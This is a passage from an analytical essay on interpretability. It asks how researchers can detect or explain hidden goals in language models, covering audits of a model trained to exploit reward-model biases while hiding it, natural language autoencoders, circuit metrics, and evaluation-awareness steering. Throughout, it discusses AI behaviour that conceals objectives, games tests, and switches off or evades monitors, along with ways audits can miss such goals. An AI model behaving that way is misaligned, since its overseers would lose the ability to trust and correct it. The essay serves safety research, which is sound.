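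### A language model with a planted objective

Researchers can test their methods on a language model whose objective they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues created one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its hidden objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned this objective in two stages.

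Researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. According to this paper, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data.

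Checking whether a model acts on the five preferences it had only read about may distinguish an objective from a collection of habits. A model with 47 separate habits would have no particular reason to act on those five, whereas a model that aims to please reward models would. An auditor could extend this test by telling the model that reward models have begun to penalise chocolate. If the model then leaves chocolate out, it meets the selection condition.

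If success in earlier audits depended on the training data, those audits partly investigated where the objective came from. The fake Oxford documents explain the objective's origin but not how it operates when the model writes a recipe.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) offers a more direct look at the model. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. In the main NLAs, the second model recovers 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

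This objective doesn't require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, although they are more reliable about its general theme than about details. Researchers can check these claims against the input, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's goals. Before the main training, the researchers also trained both copies on speculative summaries, generated by another model, of what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point in the text. This may encourage an NLA to describe activations as thoughts whether or not the description fits.

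One experiment tested whether the NLA's descriptions matter to behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Without the hint, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation where the reward information was strongest and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, and it always gave a number.

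As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, this is an edit to a belief. The model changed its answer as a reward-seeking system would, which is evidence for the selection condition. But it could equally have treated the reward as a hint about what the operator wanted, and followed that instead of the user's request. The behaviour was also fragile, since it depended on the stated size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

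### Detecting the objective or explaining it

To test NLAs on the model with the planted objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an AI auditor from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it different sets of tools. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the root cause without access to the training data. The auditor typically got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate, and then found that the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data. It didn't help auditors that could search only the documents from the initial training, because a search for "reward model" quickly found the fake paper. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help in any condition. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found, so it helped mainly by connecting them.

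This detection is impressive, but one reason not to count it as an explanation is that the scoring measured whether the auditor had established what the model knows. A model could know that reward models score chocolate highly without wanting high scores from them, just as a critic of reward models would. The results are evidence that the model has a belief relevant to its objective, and the auditor infers the objective from that belief and the model's habits.

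The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned the contents of the fake documents. Given an activation that encodes only "chocolate in a recipe", it might fill in the rest from what it learned about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an NLA could in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain, and they call the method non-mechanistic. One test would be to run the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 as it writes a chocolate recipe. If the NLA still mentioned reward models, it would be drawing on its own knowledge.

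A failed search would also be hard to interpret. When an NLA was applied to activations from just before the middle of the network, its output included the general idea of reward model biases. When one was applied two-thirds of the way through, its output included only specific biases. A team that had tried only the later layer might have concluded that the model had 47 unrelated biases.

Researchers could still use the NLA's texts to decide what to edit when looking for an explanation. An experimenter might change "reward models like chocolate" to "reward models dislike chocolate" and see whether the recipes change, but this would be another edit to a belief. To test the goal itself, the experimenter could change "please the reward model" to "help the user" and check whether the habits disappear together, including those not used to design the edit. If they did, and the model could still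 report what reward models prefer, the edited state would meet the redirection condition. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* similarly recommends NLAs for generating hypotheses, which other methods must then validate.

NLAs are better supported as detectors of a model's belief that it is being tested than as detectors of its goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, steered the model towards or away from this belief, and compared tests with real use. Each time, the NLA's descriptions mostly changed in the expected direction. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained signs of the belief, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. Comparable studies of goals would need models in which researchers had strengthened or weakened a goal by known amounts.

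### One goal or many

Recent experience with training gives reason to doubt that a single state governs all of a model's behaviour, as people often assume when they ask what "the" goal of a model is. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a single state controlled the model's behaviour everywhere, training that changed this state should have changed its behaviour everywhere.

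In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The model then misbehaved less on the test but did no better on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs worked better across different situations.

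Narrow effects don't prove that a model has many separate goals. The training may have left one broad goal untouched and taught the model that a certain action doesn't serve that goal in a certain kind of scenario. That would be a change of belief, like moving the cheese. Or the training may have added a reflex that responds to familiar dilemmas. The selection condition can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model learned that the action doesn't serve its goal, convincing it that the action now does should bring the misbehaviour back, even in the familiar dilemmas. A reflex should be much less sensitive to this information.

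Some internal states seem to have a wide influence, as the persona features in GPT-4o suggest. How far a goal extends has to be tested for each state, and researchers should limit their claims to the contexts in which the state has passed the tests. If a team finds an edit that stops a coding agent from evading its monitor, it can claim to have found a goal that operates in coding tasks. Before calling it the model's goal, the team should apply the same edit while the model negotiates a contract or manages someone's email, and check whether the edit stops the model from evading oversight there too.

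## How complete an explanation must be

If a team finds an edit that stops a coding agent from evading its monitor, they have explained part of the agent's behaviour. The team could keep adding features, attention heads and connections to their explanation almost indefinitely, so they need some idea of how much detail is enough.

### Predicting, sketching and explaining

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* starts with models that predict without explaining. Ptolemy's astronomy gives the positions of the planets, but nobody believes that its circles upon circles show why the planets move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the usual definition of a phenomenal model as one that describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but not the causal structure in between.

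Craver's main example is the set of equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical spike in a nerve cell. One term gives the current that potassium ions carry through the cell's membrane:

*potassium current = G × n⁴ × (V − V_K)*

G is the greatest conductance the membrane can reach, V is the voltage across it, and V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow. The variable n changes with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose its equation and its power to fit their measurements. The equations reproduce the spike very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that quite different equations would probably have predicted it equally well. They did not know how the membrane changes its conductance, which later researchers explained by discovering proteins that open and close to let particular ions through.

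A formula that predicts how often an agent switches off its monitor, given the deadline and how much the monitor slows the job, would also be a phenomenal model. A probe reads the network's activations, but on its own it is still like a barometer, which predicts storms without helping to cause them.

A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts but leaves gaps. Craver warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide these gaps. For example, "A deception feature represents the monitor and triggers evasion" does not specify what the feature responds to or how it affects the command, even though it sounds like an explanation. Filler terms are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders.

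An account can also be detailed and wrong. A how-possibly account describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually account describes the parts that do. For example, two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. A member of Olah's team built a curve-detecting network by hand. This network would have been only a how-possibly account if the team had not also traced the same design in the original network.

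How-possibly accounts are still useful for refuting claims that something is impossible. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that language models can test whether grammar is learnable without innate constraints, even if the models work nothing like a child's brain. Similarly, the version of Claude with a planted objective shows that a language model can learn to hide an objective, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces models that do.

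An ideally complete description would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks such a description would be too unwieldy to use, so in practice an account need only be pragmatically complete, meaning detailed enough for the purpose at hand. Mechanists do not hold that more detail is always better, although critics have often read them that way.

They do expect an explanation to cover more than the ordinary case. For an agent that switches off its monitor, Craver's requirements would include:

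- *Inhibiting conditions:* why the agent leaves the monitor alone when, for example, an instruction forbids touching it.
- *Modulating conditions:* how a tighter deadline changes the behaviour.
- *Non-standard conditions:* what happens when researchers ablate or steer parts of the network.
- *Byproducts:* side effects that play no role in the behaviour itself.

Byproducts can help decide between rival accounts. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny charge moves across the membrane. This movement seems to do nothing for the nerve cell, but any correct account of the channel has to be consistent with it. Similarly, a feature that only prepares an agent's later report might encode a cover story if the agent is evading oversight. A cover story would be surprising if the agent were merely overzealous.

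### How a good average can hide a goal

Interpretability researchers usually assess circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines two of these with a measure of behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours a certain command. Let M be the measure's average for the whole model, C its average when only the circuit is intact, R its average when only the rest of the network is intact, and B its average when everything is ablated:

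*faithfulness = (C − B) ÷ (M − B)*

*completeness = (R − B) ÷ (M − B)*

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit contributes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a stricter version of completeness, in which the circuit and the whole model should still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. This test can expose backup parts missing from the circuit, since the model would keep working while the circuit failed. A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its parts makes a large difference, at least once certain other parts are gone.

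Suppose that an agent switches off its monitor in 1,000 test runs. The monitor slows the job in 990 of them and is no obstacle in the other 10. The measure is 4 in every run for the whole model and 0 when everything is ablated. A researcher finds a circuit that responds to the slowdown, which scores 4 in the 990 runs and 0 in the 10:

*faithfulness = (990 × 4 + 10 × 0) ÷ (1,000 × 4) = 0.99*

Ablating this circuit leaves a score of 4 in only 10 runs, so completeness is 0.01. Both results are nearly perfect, but they don't establish that the agent only switches off monitors that get in its way. Another motive could show up only in the 10 runs in which the monitor was no obstacle, and the circuit's faithfulness on those runs is 0.

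The preference for small circuits makes this mistake more likely. Including the features behind the 10 unusual runs would raise faithfulness only from 0.99 to 1, so an algorithm that discards the least useful parts would probably discard those features first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the smallest circuit with an average faithfulness of at least 85%. In the agent example, a circuit could pass that threshold while missing 150 of the 1,000 runs entirely. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure of what happens when researchers remove the circuit, but it also gives extra weight to small circuits. Favouring small circuits makes sense for finding where most of a behaviour comes from, but not for ruling out a second cause.

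Errors can also cancel. If the circuit scores 6 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, its average is 4 and its faithfulness is 1, although it is wrong every time.

Published circuits have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared three circuits with the full models on a million pairs of inputs each, measuring the difference in predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name had an average divergence of 5.15 and a worst case of 14.64. Its worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit that completes a range of years with a later year did better, with an average of 2.09 and a worst case of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases,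 its most likely answer was the same as the full model's.

This test was harsher than the original one for the name circuit because the activations that replaced those outside the circuit could come from sentences with different objects and places, as well as different names. This may account for some of the divergence. The researchers also calculated how many random samples it takes to put a reliable upper bound on rare errors. With the margins they chose, bounding the 99th percentile of error with 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples, and bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236. A team that already knows which contrast matters can save effort by writing many prompts in which the monitor is no obstacle.

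A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends setting activations to zero if the circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and to their averages if it should explain only which name the model chooses. Averages preserve what stays the same across prompts, such as the need for a name, so a circuit can omit the components responsible for it and still score well.

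Researchers must also choose whether to keep all the outgoing connections of each selected part or only the ones in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all of them raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found many different circuits that did the same job, so a high score does not make a circuit the only correct explanation.

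### What else makes an explanation good

Matching the model's output is only part of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

1. *Model-level:* they explain the network, not the whole software system around it.
2. *Ontic:* they refer to real things in the network, not useful fictions.
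3. *Causal-mechanistic:* they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
4. *Falsifiable:* they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Behavioural faithfulness requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations. Circuit scores mostly measure behavioural faithfulness. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations would have done well on a behavioural test, even though nobody had shown that their variables corresponded to parts of the membrane.

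The model-level condition fits claims about agents poorly, because part of what guides an agent's behavior can be outside the network. For example, an agent might write "stop the monitor first" in a notes file and read it again an hour later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations may be insufficient for systems that use tools or contain several agents. The new mechanists don't restrict explanations to the model, because on their account the phenomenon determines a mechanism's boundaries. The notes file can therefore be a component of the mechanism if deleting the note changes what the agent does next.

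*Evaluating Explanations* sets out what makes one valid explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these qualities explanatory virtues, and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. They include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data (fruitfulness) and the ability to account for several observations together (unification). An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves this score:

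*score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation*

Suppose a researcher claims that an agent switches off monitors that slow its job, and the claim gives each observed choice a probability of 0.9. Adding "unless it suspects a test" raises the probability to 0.95 but takes 10 more bits to state. With logarithms to base 2, the exception gains about 0.078 bits per run. After 20 runs it has gained only 1.6 bits, less than the 10 it added, so the original claim is still better. After 200 runs it has gained 15.6 bits, and the researcher should accept the exception. Weighing exceptions this way is useful for claims about hidden goals, because it is easy to explain away any failed prediction by supposing that the agent is biding its time.

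Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that no current method has all the virtues. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason. Circuits are causal and falsifiable, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect.

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. And a proof that an agent behaves well on 99% of a set of inputs would not rule out misbehavior on the 1% that matters.

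A single goal is a simpler explanation of a model's behavior than a mixture of goals, habits and reflexes, but training can easily produce a mixture. It therefore seems safer to compare explanations first on the cases where their predictions differ, and to prefer the simpler one only if they predict those cases equally well.

### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it no longer aims mainly for complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by progress in that work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, networks compensate for ablations, and the behaviours that now matter most involve long runs that use many tools. The team now picks a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

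Google DeepMind cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, as its leading example of partial understanding being sufficient. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

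It was enough to show that the 0% could not be taken at face value. The 8% is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty with such experiments is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from side effects of steering. Steering with random vectors of the same size can help check this. Even if the vector works as intended, 8% is the rate for a steered model in situations that Anthropic designed to reveal misbehaviour, so it may not be the rate in ordinary use. The rate also does not show whether the cases of misbehaviour share a goal.

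Google DeepMind's position is closer to the mechanists' than it may appear. Craver defends explanations as practically useful because someone who knows a system's mechanism can predict and control it in a wider range of conditions. Google DeepMind's practical tasks include tests of understanding, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a mechanism researchers need to know to predict and intervene reliably.

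### Evidence that convinces other people

Ryan Greenblatt raises a separate problem in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. He doubts that evidence from activations alone would persuade the relevant people to withdraw a company's valuable model, even if the method had strong theoretical and empirical support. He thinks they would need to see the model do something they could recognise as bad.

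This is a claim about persuasion, not truth, and it may be too pessimistic. Patients accept surgery based on a scan they can't read because doctors have often compared such scans with what they found when they operated. Researchers could build a similar record for an interpretability method using models whose misbehaviour later became obvious. But that record would depend on behaviour, so it could not include goals that never show in behaviour.

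Greenblatt still sees several uses for methods that look inside models. They could help researchers find an input on which the model clearly misbehaves, although a search that tries too hard can make almost any model look bad. A company could use a detector to test ways of removing misalignment, or take precautions that don't require everyone's agreement. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of behaviour that people have already seen. For example, it is public that agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, but people disagree about why.

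### Detectors, levers and explanations

How much a team needs to know depends on what it wants to do:

| Aim | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Choose which runs to review | A detector with known error rates on similar runs |
| Suppress a behaviour | A lever with tolerable side effects, plus continued testing |
| Show that a model can misbehave | A lever or an input that produces recognisable misbehaviour |
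| Decide between two motives | An explanation of the cases where they predict different actions |
| Predict behaviour in new situations | An explanation that covers inhibiting and modulating conditions |
| Rule out a goal | An account of everything that drives the relevant behaviour |

An intervention can work for a long time without anyone knowing when it will stop working. Craver describes Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, and they kept following this rule when Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless. Similarly, a team that subtracts an evaluation-awareness vector from every new model might keep getting plausible test results after a new model had begun to recognise tests in a different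 way.

A team can predict what an agent will do in a new situation without understanding the whole network. If the team knows that a feature responds to slow processes, and that an explicit prohibition blocks the feature's effect on the command, it can predict what will happen with an unfamiliar monitor under unfamiliar rules. A detector could make the same prediction only if its correlation happened to hold in that situation.

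Ruling out a goal is much harder, because failing to find its components does not show that it is absent. The team would have to show that other causes fully account for what the agent does, including in the rare situations where the goal would make a difference. If a circuit accounts for 99% of the behaviour, a hidden goal could still cause the remaining 1%. No one has such a complete account of a language-model agent, so a company can at most report which goals its methods would probably have found and in which situations it looked for them.
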